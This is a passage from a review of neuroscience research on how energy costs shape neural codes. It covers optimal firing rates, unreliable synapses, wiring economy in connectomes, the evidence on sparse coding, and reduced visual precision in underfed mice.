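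Both figures are well above the 1 neuron in 312 that Lennie thinks the cortex has enough energy to support. The two results are compatible because Levy and Baxter's optimum gives the most information per unit of energy, while Lennie's limit comes from the total energy supply. Lennie estimates that if 3% of neurons were strongly active in each working region, less than 10% of the cortex could work at once. Lennie suggests that this limit is a physiological reason for attention, which would help direct energy to the regions that need it.

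The value of *r* also depends on the length of the time step, because a longer step includes more upkeep. In the revised budget for rodent cortex, a spike and its effects use about as much ATP as one second of silence. With steps of 10 milliseconds, *r* is therefore a little over 100, and the best chance of a spike is 3.3% per step, or about 3.3 spikes per second. With steps of 100 milliseconds, *r* is about 11, and the best rate is about 1.6 spikes per second. (Neither Levy and Baxter nor Howarth and colleagues make this calculation.) The best rate under this theory is low in both cases, but calculating it exactly requires a figure for how finely the receiving neuron distinguishes the timing of spikes.

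### Why the sparsest code is not the most efficient

Neurons have a most energy-efficient firing rate only because they use energy while silent. A spike carries more information the rarer it is, so if silence used no energy, firing less often would always give more bits per unit of energy. In practice, a neuron that hardly ever fires still uses this energy but conveys almost nothing.

Higher upkeep therefore favours more spikes. Suppose a silent step uses 1 unit of energy and a spike adds 99, so that *r* is 100 and the best chance of a spike is 3.3%. If upkeep rises to 11 units, a step with a spike uses 110 units, only ten times as much as a silent step, and the best chance of a spike rises to 16%. Upkeep has a similar effect in cells that don't spike. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* reports that the light-sensitive cells of four fly species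 use about 20% of their maximum energy to maintain their resting potential in the dark. The cells use fewer ATP molecules per bit as they transmit more information.

Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry argue in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* that upkeep matters less when an animal is in a hurry. A cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information at a rate set by the chase. Every code that delivers that rate requires the same upkeep, so upkeep doesn't affect which code is best. An animal surveying its surroundings at leisure can choose its own rate, but a slower rate means spending energy on upkeep for longer. Levy and Baxter's ratio fits the leisurely case, and a hunting animal may do better with more spikes than the ratio implies.

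Balasubramanian and colleagues also extend the result to codes with more than two symbols, such as bursts of one, two or three spikes. Without noise, the best probability for a symbol that uses energy *E* is e^(−β*E*), where β makes the probabilities add up to 1. For six symbols that use 1 to 6 units of energy, β is 0.685, and each symbol is about half as common as the one before it. For two symbols that use 1 and *r* units, the rule reduces to *x* + *x*^*r* = 1, where *x* is the probability of the symbol that uses 1 unit.

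### Noise and graded signals

With noise, the most energy-efficient code may not use the lowest-energy symbol most often. When Balasubramanian and colleagues gave each of the six symbols a 50% chance of arriving as one of its neighbours, the lowest-energy symbol became less common than the one with the next-lowest energy. A low-energy symbol is of little use if the receiver often mistakes it for another, so the best code for a noisy system may use a symbol that takes more energy because it is more reliable.

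Some neurons don't spike and instead signal with graded voltages, which vary smoothly. In the blowfly's retina, by a 1998 estimate, a single chemical synapse uses about 10,000 ATP molecules to transmit a bit, and a photoreceptor or interneuron uses 1 million to 10 million, similar to a spiking neuron. Even the synapse uses far more energy than the minimum that thermal noise allows, which Levy and colleagues give as about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than the energy from one ATP molecule.

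*Energy-Efficient Coding with Discrete Stochastic Events* (Schreiber, Machens and colleagues, 2002) examines how randomness in a cell's molecules affects its energy use. In the paper's model, a membrane has *N* sodium channels, and the input sets the chance that each one is open. Each channel opens or closes at random, so the same input opens a different number of channels each time. With more channels the randomness averages out, but the information grows only with the logarithm of *N*, while the energy for signalling grows in proportion to *N*. In one example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 channels doubles the energy for signalling but raises the calculated information only from 3.3 to 3.8 bits. The paper also cites a figure of over 100,000 ATP per bit for the blowfly synapse.

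For this reason, several weak pathways can carry information on less energy than one strong pathway. Upkeep again limits the saving. If upkeep were zero, the most efficient system in the model would have a single channel. In the same example, the most efficient number is about 365 if upkeep equals the energy used by 500 open channels, and rises to about 2,200 if it equals that used by 5,000. Efficiency drops quickly when the membrane has too few channels but slowly when it has too many, so a cell could add some for extra precision without wasting much energy. A noisy input lowers the most efficient number, because extra channels then reproduce the noise more faithfully. Schreiber and colleagues point out that a class of interneurons in the blowfly's colour pathway, where signals are noisier, has fewer synapses than comparable cells outside that pathway.

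The best inputs in the model keep most channels closed most of the time and occasionally open nearly all of them. They avoid the middle of the range, where the number of open channels varies most. This resembles a sparse code within a single cell, and in one example it gave roughly twice as many bits per unit of energy as bell-shaped inputs.

Passing a signal from cell to cell is inefficient in this model because each cell adds its own noise. Two cells in series with 1,000 channels each use as much energy for signalling as 2,000 channels but convey only as much information as 500. Schreiber and colleagues conclude that an efficient nervous system should connect cells in series only where they process the signal rather than merely pass it on.

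### Unreliable synapses

In Attwell and Laughlin's budget, only a quarter of release sites release a vesicle when a spike arrives. The energy used to send the spike is wasted only if every site in a connection fails, which is rare when there are many sites. If a connection has ten sites and each releases a vesicle a quarter of the time, independently of the others, at least one vesicle is released on 94% of spikes. The connection uses an average of 2.5 vesicles per spike instead of 10. The receiving neuron still detects nearly every spike, although the size of its response varies.

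*Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) shows with model synapses that the information per vesicle released can increase as failures become more common. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) add in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* that synaptic noise increases information per release under a broad range of conditions, but increases total information only under restricted ones. So unreliable synapses usually lose information, and they are efficient only because they save proportionally more energy.

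Studying a single synapse is also a narrow test, because an animal depends on what the whole network achieves. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) modelled entire networks that had to solve a task and found that synaptic failures still improved energy efficiency. The networks used most of their energy at a small subset of important synapses.

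Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, fitted a model to five published sets of recordings and estimated that a synapse's precision, the inverse of the variance in its response, rises with the fifth power of its energy budget. On that estimate, doubling precision would take only about 15% more energy, so making synapses less reliable looks like a poor way to save energy. But they inferred the energy, in arbitrary units, from the synapses' responses rather than measuring it. The exponent follows from the formulas they chose for the energy used to pump calcium and recycle vesicles, so it is not yet a reliable figure for ATP.

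Stone combined this relation with a standard formula for information in a noisy channel. In the resulting model, a synapse of normal strength conveys about 3.6 bits per spike. Halving its strength halves the energy but leaves only 1.2 bits, and doubling it doubles the energy but gives only 6.1 bits, so normal strength gives the most bits per joule. However, Stone chose a constant that puts this peak in efficiency at normal strength, so the model predicts how quickly efficiency falls on either side of the peak but can't explain why the peak is there.

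### What wiring economy minimises

The other way to save energy is to send spikes over shorter distances. Wiring economy is the tendency of a network to keep its connections short or few, which reduces volume, delay and energy use. The idea goes back more than a century to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who proposed that the shapes of neurons follow laws that conserve material, time and space, though he did not list energy. As *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* recounts, Cajal saw that these laws could conflict, with some neurons "sacrificing economy of matter in favor of economy of time".

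Shortening an axon of a given thickness saves material, space, time and energy. Making it thicker speeds up its spikes, but the axon then takes up more space and, because it has more membrane, uses more energy per spike. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* therefore treats time, energy and space as separate constraints, and notes that faster signalling loses more energy.

The best-known quantitative result, from *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits* (Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens, 2002), is that delays are shortest when wire, meaning axons and dendrites, fills 3/5 of the cortex. If every axon became 1% thicker, spikes would travel about 0.5% faster, because speed in an axon without insulation grows with the square root of its thickness. But the thicker axons would also make the tissue swell, which would push their targets further apart. If wire fills a fraction φ of the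 volume, distances grow by 2φ/(3 − φ) per cent. When φ is 3/5, this is exactly 0.5%, so the extra distance cancels the extra speed. Thicker axons would shorten delays if there were less wire than this, and thinner axons would if there were more.

Chklovskii and colleagues then measured the wire fraction in electron microscope images of mouse brain. It was 59% in visual cortex, 62% in olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus, averaging 58.5%. These figures are for neuropil, the mesh of fibres and synapses between cell bodies. Including cell bodies and blood vessels would put the fraction between 50% and 66%, depending on which of them count as wire.

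The match is impressive, but the equation also implies that a somewhat different wire fraction would barely lengthen delays. Moving from 50% wire to the optimum would shorten them by less than 1%, though Chklovskii and colleagues do not calculate this figure. So small a gain in speed seems unlikely to hold the fraction near three-fifths by itself. They do show that the same fraction also allows the most synapses for a given delay, and they acknowledge that evolution may have optimised something else, with the three-fifths as a consequence. The derivation leaves out energy, which would favour thinner axons than the ones that minimise delay.

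Individual axons are also longer than the shortest possible wiring would require. In *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*, Budd, Kovács and colleagues (2010) reconstructed the branching axons of excitatory and inhibitory cortical neurons and found that their layout is a compromise between saving wire and limiting delay, much as Cajal had proposed.

### Longer wires for shorter paths

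Brains do not appear to minimise wiring above all else, since rearranging their parts can shorten the total length. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) kept every connection but used an algorithm to swap the positions of the parts. This reduced the total wiring among 95 areas of macaque cortex by 32%, and among 277 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 48%.

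The macaque figure probably overstates what a real brain could save, because the algorithm could swap a tiny area with one more than twenty times its size. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, the saving fell to 12.5%. Human brains also seem to have longer wiring than necessary. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* applied the same kind of test to brain scans of 280 people and found this in every one.

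Long connections account for much of the excess. More than 10% of the macaque connections join areas over 40 millimetres apart. Kaiser and Hilgetag also built networks that kept the parts where they were but favoured connections between neighbours. These networks needed up to 90% less wire, but signals took significantly more steps to get from one part to another. In the real brains, the average number of steps was close to the lowest possible.

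This suggests that brains accept longer wires in return for shorter paths, a trade-off that many network neuroscientists now regard as basic to how brains are organised. It would also fit Schreiber and colleagues' finding that every relay adds noise. But randomly connected networks in the same study also had paths nearly as short as possible, so almost any scattering of long connections would produce short paths. The short paths are therefore stronger evidence that long connections are useful than that natural selection favoured them for that reason.

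### Tests on connectomes

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, and recent ones are detailed enough to test wiring economy cell by cell. In *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, Salova and Kovács (2025) examined connectomes of most of a fruit fly's central brain and of small pieces of mouse and human cortex. In all three, the chance that two neurons are connected falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. When they shuffled the neurons' positions but kept the connections, the wiring became about twice as long in the fly, three times as long in the mouse and more than six times as long in the human sample.

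Salova and Kovács describe the wiring as highly optimal, but they compared it with random arrangements, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag compared it with the best arrangement an algorithm could find. The two conclusions are compatible because wiring can be far shorter than a random arrangement and still be longer than necessary.

Distance also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. The best-connected neuron in the mouse sample had 881 partners, about ten times as many as a model based only on distance predicts. The influence of distance also varies within a single brain. *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks (2026)* analysed 139,255 neurons across the whole fly brain. In the visual system, neurons connect almost exclusively with their immediate neighbours, while in the antennal lobes, which process smells, function matters more than anywhere else in the brain.

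None of this shows whether short wiring helps or hinders what a brain can do. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, coupled the fly connectome to a model of its eye and trained the strengths of the existing connections on three visual tasks. They then did the same with randomised versions. On judging which colour had more dots and on telling circles from stars, the real wiring beat random networks that had the same distribution of connection lengths. (Every version was almost perfect at telling blue from yellow.)

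They state in their summary that the fly's real wiring is more accurate for the same total wiring length, but one of their comparisons contradicts this. They removed connections from a network with unrestricted random connections until its total length equalled the fly's. This network had fewer but longer connections, and it was more accurate than the real one. The fly's wiring was the most accurate only among networks with the same mix of short and long connections.

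However, the model probably overstates the benefit of long connections. A signal takes one step to cross any connection, whatever its length, and the networks had only three steps to reach a decision. In a living fly, a signal would take longer to travel along a longer axon. The experiment therefore supports the view that long connections improve performance, but it doesn't show how much they would improve it if signals took longer to cross them.

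### How much of this is about energy

Most of these studies use the length of connections, sometimes multiplied by their strength, as a proxy for all the resources needed to build, maintain and use them. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* says that exactly what resources biological connections use "remains unresolved". Since shorter wires save space, time and energy, a finding that wires are short can't show which of these savings mattered.

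The energy budgets can be used to estimate roughly how much energy shorter wiring would save. In the revised budget for rodent cortex, spikes account for 21% of signalling energy, and the axon uses about four-fifths of that. Shortening every axon in the grey matter by a tenth would therefore save less than 2% of signalling energy on spikes, plus the energy needed to maintain the resting potential of the removed length. Synaptic currents use far more energy, and shorter wires don't reduce them. The case for an energy saving is stronger in the cerebellum, where granule cells use most of their energy to maintain their resting potentials.

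A longer wire can even save energy if it replaces a relay neuron. On the same budget, sending a spike along a centimetre of thin axon takes about 24 million ATP molecules, while making one more neuron fire, with all the synaptic activity that follows, takes about 447 million. A direct connection would have to be about 18 centimetres longer to use more energy per spike than the relay. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the upkeep of the extra axon and any useful work by the relay's other synapses. But it means the long connections in Kaiser and Hilgetag's networks do not necessarily use more energy in exchange for speed.

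A connection's energy use also depends on how often it carries spikes, which a connectome does not record. A long axon that rarely carries spikes may use less energy than a short one that carries them constantly. If saving energy shaped the wiring, connections that carry spikes often should tend to be shorter than less active ones of the same thickness. Saving space alone would not predict this difference.

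## Evidence that energy costs shaped neural codes

The idea that energy shaped the brain's code combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The limit claim is that the brain's energy supply rules out some codes its neurons could otherwise use. An energy budget can support this claim by showing that a code would use more ATP than the brain can make.

According to the selection claim, natural selection favoured neural codes that carry more information for the energy they use. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers look for features of real codes that maximise information per unit of energy. Such a feature is good evidence only if selection for as much information as possible, or for good memory, would have produced a different one.

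The regulation claim is that energy still affects the code during an animal's life. To test it, experimenters have to change an animal's energy supply and record its neurons' activity. The claim could be false even if the selection claim is true, because evolution may have produced an economical code that individual animals cannot adjust.

### What the energy supply rules out

Most neurons fire far less than they would if they maximised information. Balasubramanian and Berry (2001), in *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina*, note that a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to recover from a spike, so it would produce the most varied signal by firing in about half of all 5-millisecond intervals, or roughly 100 times per second. Ganglion cells in the salamander retina fire only 1 to 5 times per second, and pyramidal cells in rat cortex 1 to 4 times.

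A whole cortex could not fire at 100 spikes per second, because by Lennie's estimates even 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole human body uses. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget for rodents, raising the rate from 4 to 100 spikes per second would multiply signalling energy by about 20.

The limit claim is therefore well supported, although it applies to averages, which individual neurons can exceed. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, found that neurons in macaque visual cortex fired faster during a difficult visual task than theoretical estimates based on metabolic limits. (The bias of electrodes towards active neurons would exaggerate the difference.)

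The brain's energy supply is a product of evolution. An animal that ate more and had more blood vessels in its brain could support more spikes, so the claim that energy supply limits spiking can't explain why the supply is no larger. It also doesn't explain which of the codes within that limit a brain will use, and codes that use the same energy can carry very different amounts of information.

### Bursts in the salamander retina

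Balasubramanian and Berry tested whether real neurons use the most energy-efficient code available to them. They showed a randomly flickering screen to retinas removed from larval tiger salamanders and recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. The 12 cells that stayed stable for long enough fired short bursts one to three times per second and were silent in between. When the researchers repeated the same flicker, the number of spikes in a burst typically varied by only about half a spike.

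They treated each size of burst as a symbol in a code. If 50 milliseconds of silence uses 1 unit of energy and each spike adds *b* units, a burst of *n* spikes uses:

energy = 1 + *b* · *n*

In a simulated ganglion cell, the charge crossing the membrane rose in proportion to the number of spikes, which supported this straight-line relation. Balasubramanian and Berry measured the noise in each real cell by repeating the flicker 30 or 60 times. They then calculated which mix of burst sizes would carry the most information per unit of energy, and chose the value of *b* that brought this mix closest to the recorded mix.

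The theory fit the data well. Large bursts were rare, as it predicts for symbols that use a lot of energy. Most cells also produced fewer one-spike bursts than expected if frequency declined steadily with burst size. One-spike bursts were less reliable in these cells, and the theory predicts that an efficient code uses unreliable symbols less often. A version of the theory without noise did not predict the shortage of one-spike bursts, and a version without energy use did not predict the rarity of large ones.

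The rarity of large bursts is weaker evidence than it seems, because *b* could be adjusted to fit the data. Without noise, the theory can match any decline by a constant factor. If each burst size is half as common as the one before, *b* = 1 fits exactly, and if each is a quarter as common, *b* = 4.8 does. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The shortage of one-spike bursts is a stricter test, because Balasubramanian and Berry measured the noise separately.

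Even then, *b* is only a penalty for each spike, and the fit would be just as good if extra spikes were undesirable for some reason other than the ATP they use. Balasubramanian and Berry also found that cells with a higher *b* fired less often, as they would in an energy-efficient code. But they estimated *b* from burst sizes, and a cell that produces mostly small bursts will tend to have both a high *b* and a low firing rate. Measuring each cell's energy use independently would make the test much stronger.

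A retina in a dish may also behave differently from one in an awake animal. Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues (2023), in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, recorded from ganglion cell axons on their way to the brain. The median baseline firing rate was 20 spikes per second in awake mice, compared with 2 under anaesthesia. Some cells had such high baseline rates that they signalled mainly by falling silent when the light dimmed. Awake retinas sent about as much information per second as anaesthetised or isolated ones, but less per spike.

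Boissonnet and colleagues conclude that the awake retina uses a dense code, in which many neurons are active at once. They also found that a simple decoder, which adds up weighted firing rates, worked better on the awake responses, so the extra spikes may make the signal easier for the brain to use. Their study used mice and the earlier one used salamanders, so the new result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does make generalising from isolated retinas risky.

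*Synchronized amplification of local information transmission by peripheral retinal input* reports that a sudden change at the edge of the visual field switches retinal ganglion cells from a code that conserves energy to one that transmits more information. The paper's interpretation is that this lets the cells use spikes when the scene is most likely to contain something new. If that is right, no single measure of efficiency in a steady environment can capture what the retina is adapted to do.

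### Firing rates in monkey cortex

A noiseless neuron with a fixed average firing rate has the most varied output when its spike counts follow an exponential distribution. Zero is then the most common count, and each additional spike reduces the probability by the same factor. Levy and Baxter, among others, suggested that neurons might use this distribution because it conveys the most information for a given energy budget.

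*Firing Rate Distributions and Efficiency of Information Transmission of Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Treves, Panzeri and colleagues, 1999) tested this idea on 15 face-responsive neurons in two macaques watching a five-minute video of familiar laboratory scenes. The researchers counted spikes in windows of 50 to 800 milliseconds, which gave 110 distributions. At a significance level where a correct model should fail about once in 110 tests, an exponential distribution failed 92 times (84%). It also failed 75% of the time for 14 neurons in another monkey that looked at still images.

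They then tried a model in which nothing is optimised. The input current to the neuron varies slowly as the scene changes and quickly because of noise, and both variations follow a bell curve. The neuron's firing rate is proportional to how far the current exceeds a threshold. This model failed on only 15% of the video distributions and on one of the 56 from still images. It has more adjustable parameters than the exponential, though the statistical test partly corrected for this.

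A distribution of firing rates that looks roughly energy-efficient can arise just because a neuron adds up many inputs and ignores those below a threshold. This makes the shape of the distribution poor evidence for selection. But the model used by Treves and colleagues doesn't explain why average rates are low, because they fitted the gap between the average input and the threshold to the data. Selection for saving energy could have set that gap.

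It is also debatable how closely the distributions should fit an exponential. Baddeley and colleagues had analysed many of the same recordings and described the distributions as approximately exponential. Willmore and colleagues later found that exponentials described responses in three visual areas well. With enough data, a statistical test can reject a distribution that is only slightly wrong, and the exponential is exactly optimal only for a noiseless neuron. Treves and colleagues estimated that their neurons carried 50% to 70% of the maximum information per spike for a code with the same sparseness, and called this moderately efficient.

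### Making synapses stronger or weaker

The selection claim has better support at synapses, where experimenters can change the feature they are testing. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* (2015), Harris, Jolivet and colleagues studied synapses between retinal axons and cells in the thalamus, which relays visual signals to the cortex. In slices of rodent brain, they used an electrode to imitate synaptic currents larger or smaller than normal.

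Larger currents carried more information, but the normal size carried the most information per unit of energy, counting the ATP needed for synaptic currents and spikes in the receiving cell. In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (2019), Harris and colleagues used recordings and simulations to study the next synapse in the pathway, from the thalamus to the cortex. Each of these synapses has only a small effect on whether the receiving cell fires, yet efficiency again fell when they made the synapses stronger or weaker.

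These experiments can distinguish a need for information from a need to save energy, because the two would lead to different synaptic strengths. Their main weakness is that a brain slice lacks much of a living brain's activity. A peak at the normal strength also doesn't show how much natural selection mattered compared with processes that adjust synapses during an animal's life.

### Comparing flies

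If natural selection favours saving energy, animals that need less visual information should have photoreceptors that use less energy. *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* compares equivalent photoreceptors in four fly species. In bright light, a photoreceptor transmits about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and about 1,100 in the much larger flesh fly *Sarcophaga*. Energy use in bright light varied about 25-fold across the four species. The cells with the highest information rate therefore transmit between five and six times as much information as those with the lowest, but use more than four times as much energy per bit.

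Spare capacity also uses energy when it brings no benefit. In very dim light, all four species transmit nearly the same amount of information because so few photons arrive. Yet in complete darkness, the large flies' photoreceptors use about 20 times as much ATP as those of *D. melanogaster*. A fruit fly with a flesh fly's photoreceptors would therefore use much more energy for speed it might never need.

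This means that selection should strongly favor removing spare capacity, but it doesn't show that selection did so. The comparison covers only four species, two of them closely related. The larger flies also have larger eyes and fly faster, so their cells differ for several reasons. The researchers calculated ATP use from the cells' voltage and electrical resistance rather than measuring it directly.

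Related animals can also make different trade-offs between information and energy. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compares H1, a neuron that responds to visual motion, in blowflies and flesh flies. For the same stimulus, the blowfly's neuron sent 20% more information but fired about 45% faster, so each spike carried roughly a sixth less information. Raising flesh flies in different visual surroundings made no significant difference to the neuron, which makes an inherited difference between the two groups more likely. The blowfly's less efficient code would be hard to explain if only energy per bit mattered, but it may benefit a fly that needs more information.

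### Other reasons for a sparse code

Even if sparse codes save energy, natural selection may have favoured them for other reasons. One is that natural images have a sparse structure, since any one scene contains only a few of the possible edges and shapes. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* describes a model, built by Olshausen and Field, that represents each image as a weighted sum of simple patterns. The model learned these patterns from natural images, with the constraint that most weights be close to zero for any given image. The learned patterns resembled the preferred stimuli of simple cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals.

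This model does not include ATP, so its match to V1 can't show whether energy mattered. The condition that keeps most weights near zero penalizes activity, and *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* describes sparse coding as giving the most accurate representation with the least neural activity. A modeller can treat the penalty as a measure of energy use or as an assumption about images, and the model learns the same patterns either way.

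Neural codes may also be sparse because sparseness helps memory. If a network of 1,000 neurons stores random patterns with 500 neurons active in each, any two patterns share about 250 active neurons, and learning one is likely to disturb the other. With only 20 active neurons per pattern, the average overlap is less than one neuron. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* cites an earlier proposal that V1 uses a sparse code because it is efficient for storing information and learning associations.

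Sparse codes may also be easier for other neurons to use. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that they provide a simple code for later stages of processing and that simple learning rules can change them quickly. In the awake mouse retina, however, one simple decoder worked better on denser activity.

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argue that researchers have overlooked the drawbacks of sparse codes. If each neuron responds to very few things, what an animal learns about one thing is less likely to carry over to similar things. They also argue that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses can allow fast learning and large memory capacity without such sparse activity. These arguments weaken both the memory explanation and the general case for very sparse codes. A brain that needs to generalise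 might use more spikes than is best for saving energy.

These explanations are compatible with each other and with the selection claim. If a code both helps with memory and saves energy, measuring how sparse it is can't show how much each advantage contributed to its selection.

### How sparse the cortex is

Estimates of sparseness differ partly because researchers measure different things. Population sparseness is how few neurons respond to a given stimulus, and lifetime sparseness is how few stimuli a given neuron responds to. Willmore and colleagues showed that a code can be sparse by one measure but not the other, and that it can have high lifetime sparseness whether it uses many spikes or few. High lifetime sparseness therefore does not guarantee low energy use.

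Some recordings suggest very sparse activity. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that, in awake macaques, only about 0.5% of neurons responded to a natural image at more than half their maximum strength. This fraction, 1 in 200, is close to the 1 in 220 that Lennie's calculation allows with the newer estimate of energy per spike, but the agreement means little because the two figures define strong activity differently and Lennie assumed that all other neurons are silent.

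By contrast, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". It cites evidence that the lifetime sparseness of V1 neurons is moderate and varies widely, even between neighbours. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if many neurons respond weakly, because counting only responses above half the maximum excludes those neurons.

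A population can also look sparse without using a different small group of neurons for each stimulus. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* calls this pseudosparse coding. If the same few neurons responded strongly to every picture, most of the population would be quiet and the code would use few spikes, but it would still be inefficient because the activity would carry little information about which picture the animal was seeing.

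Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex*, found that V1 responses in ferrets watching natural films became less sparse as the animals gained visual experience. If the cortex were adapted to be as sparse as possible, its responses might have become sparser instead. In rats, responses were sparser under anaesthesia than when the animals were awake, so anaesthesia may have made the cortex look too sparse in some earlier studies, as it did for the mouse retina.

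The decrease in sparseness in young ferrets doesn't rule out a sparse code in adults. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* shows that a sparse coding model can also become less sparse while it learns. In macaques, Willmore and colleagues found that lifetime sparseness did not increase from V1 to V2 to V4, areas that process visual signals in succession. They concluded that the code isn't simply adapted to be as sparse as possible, but that it could still carry as much information as possible for a limited average firing rate.

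The energy-efficient code is usually not the sparsest one, so evidence against maximal sparseness counts against selection for energy efficiency only if activity also exceeds the efficient level. That level depends on noise and on the energy needed to maintain the neurons. Few studies measure activity, noise and maintenance energy in the same neurons.

The claim that selection for energy efficiency shaped neural codes has moderate support. The best evidence comes from the experiments on synaptic strength, which found efficiency where a need for information alone would predict something else. Support is weaker for the narrower claim that cortical activity is sparse because sparse activity uses less energy, since memory, learning and the structure of images could have produced similar codes.

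### What underfed mice give up

Insects and worms reduce some neural functions when food is scarce. Fruit flies, for example, shut down pathways they need for long-term memory. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which switching these pathways back on restored the flies' memory but made them less likely to survive. This also supports the selection claim because it links the brain's energy use to survival, although long-term memory is not the same as a firing code.

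Padamsey and colleagues tested whether the mammalian cortex also saves energy. They gave male mice less food for at least two to three weeks, reducing their weight to 85% of normal, and compared them with mice that ate freely. All the mice could eat until they were full before recordings, so that the results would reflect long-term food shortage rather than immediate hunger.

The researchers recorded from excitatory neurons near the surface of V1 while awake mice watched a film of natural scenes. Excitatory synaptic currents were 29% smaller in underfed mice, so they calculated that the neurons needed 29% less ATP to pump out the sodium from these currents. The neurons' firing rate and spike shape did not change.

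The researchers checked the calculation in mice whose neurons contained a fluorescent ATP sensor. They blocked ATP production and measured how fast the remaining supply ran down. It ran down more slowly in the underfed mice during the film, but not without visual stimulation, which suggests that these mice saved energy by using less of it to process visual signals.

The synapses used less energy in underfed mice because each open AMPA receptor, a channel that glutamate opens, let less current through. Its conductance was 37% lower. The number of channels that opened did not change significantly, and the sending neurons seemed to release as much transmitter as before.

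In underfed mice, the neurons kept firing at the same rate because a higher resistance and a resting potential closer to the threshold made up for the smaller currents. The current fell by 29% and the resistance rose by 22%. An input's effect on the membrane potential depends on current times resistance, so the response would be about 13% smaller. The measured response was 17% smaller. The resting potential was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold, so this smaller response covered the same fraction of the distance to a spike. The estimated ATP needed to maintain the resting potential did not change significantly.

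But these changes made the neurons less precise. Random fluctuations in the membrane potential became larger, and because the threshold was closer, they triggered spikes more often. Neurons in V1 usually respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle. In underfed mice, they responded more to weak inputs and less to strong ones, which kept the average firing rate steady but made their tuning to angle 32% broader.

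The loss affected fine distinctions. A decoder using the neurons' activity could distinguish an outdoor scene from the inside of a cage equally well in both groups, but it was worse at distinguishing similar scenes when the activity came from underfed mice. Padamsey and colleagues also trained mice to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. Underfed mice did significantly worse when the patterns differed by 7.5 degrees, but not when they differed by 10 or 5 degrees. Both groups found the smaller differences harder.

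The underfed mice saved energy on synaptic currents and lost precision, but their neurons did not fire less. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of cortical signalling energy to postsynaptic receptors, so a 29% cut there would save about 15% of the total. By the same estimates, firing about 18% fewer spikes would have saved a similar amount, though neither group makes this comparison. In one sense the mice's code became less sparse, because each neuron responded to a wider range of angles.

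The hormone leptin seems to control the change. Fat cells release leptin in proportion to body fat, and underfed mice had much less leptin. When Padamsey and colleagues gave underfed mice leptin for 10 days, the neurons' tuning and the decoder's performance returned to normal. Precision also recovered after the mice had eaten freely for several days and regained their weight. Short-term changes in glucose and stress hormones could not explain the loss of precision.

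With enough leptin, underfed mice could still support precise vision, at least for 10 days, which suggests that their neurons had not simply run out of ATP. Their brains appear to have reduced precision in response to a signal about the body's energy reserves, perhaps before a shortage reached the neurons.

### Female mice and a model of the trade-off

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, repeated parts of the experiment with female mice and compared the results with their earlier data from males. Females needed a 39% cut in food intake to reach the same 15% weight loss, compared with 27% for males.

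| Change in underfed mice | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | 72% lower | 28% lower, not significant |
| Time for ATP to fall by half after the block | 24% longer | 12% longer, not significant |
| Selectivity for angle | 27% lower | 13% lower, not significant |

Female mice kept more of their leptin than males did, which fits the idea that leptin controls the change. Food shortage may still affect the female cortex. Each change was in the same direction as in males and about half as large or less, and the experiment had too few animals to compare the sexes directly. Padamsey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller effect. They suggest that females may save energy in other ways, such as by reducing reproductive functions.

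The results from males also pose a problem for theories that treat an energy shortage as a cap on firing. *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes under Metabolic Stress* (Hung, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) compares two existing models with the mouse data. The first model limits the average firing rate, which lowers the peak of a neuron's response without broadening its tuning. It matches the observed peak only if firing drops by 24%. The second holds the peak constant, so broadening the tuning by 32% also raises the average firing rate by 32%.

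Their own model keeps the average rate fixed. It assumes that a neuron with less energy moves to the least noisy state that its energy supply allows. They used a simulated neuron to work out how noise depends on energy. As energy falls, the response becomes lower and broader. A 32% increase in width requires a 24% lower peak, because the average rate stays the same.

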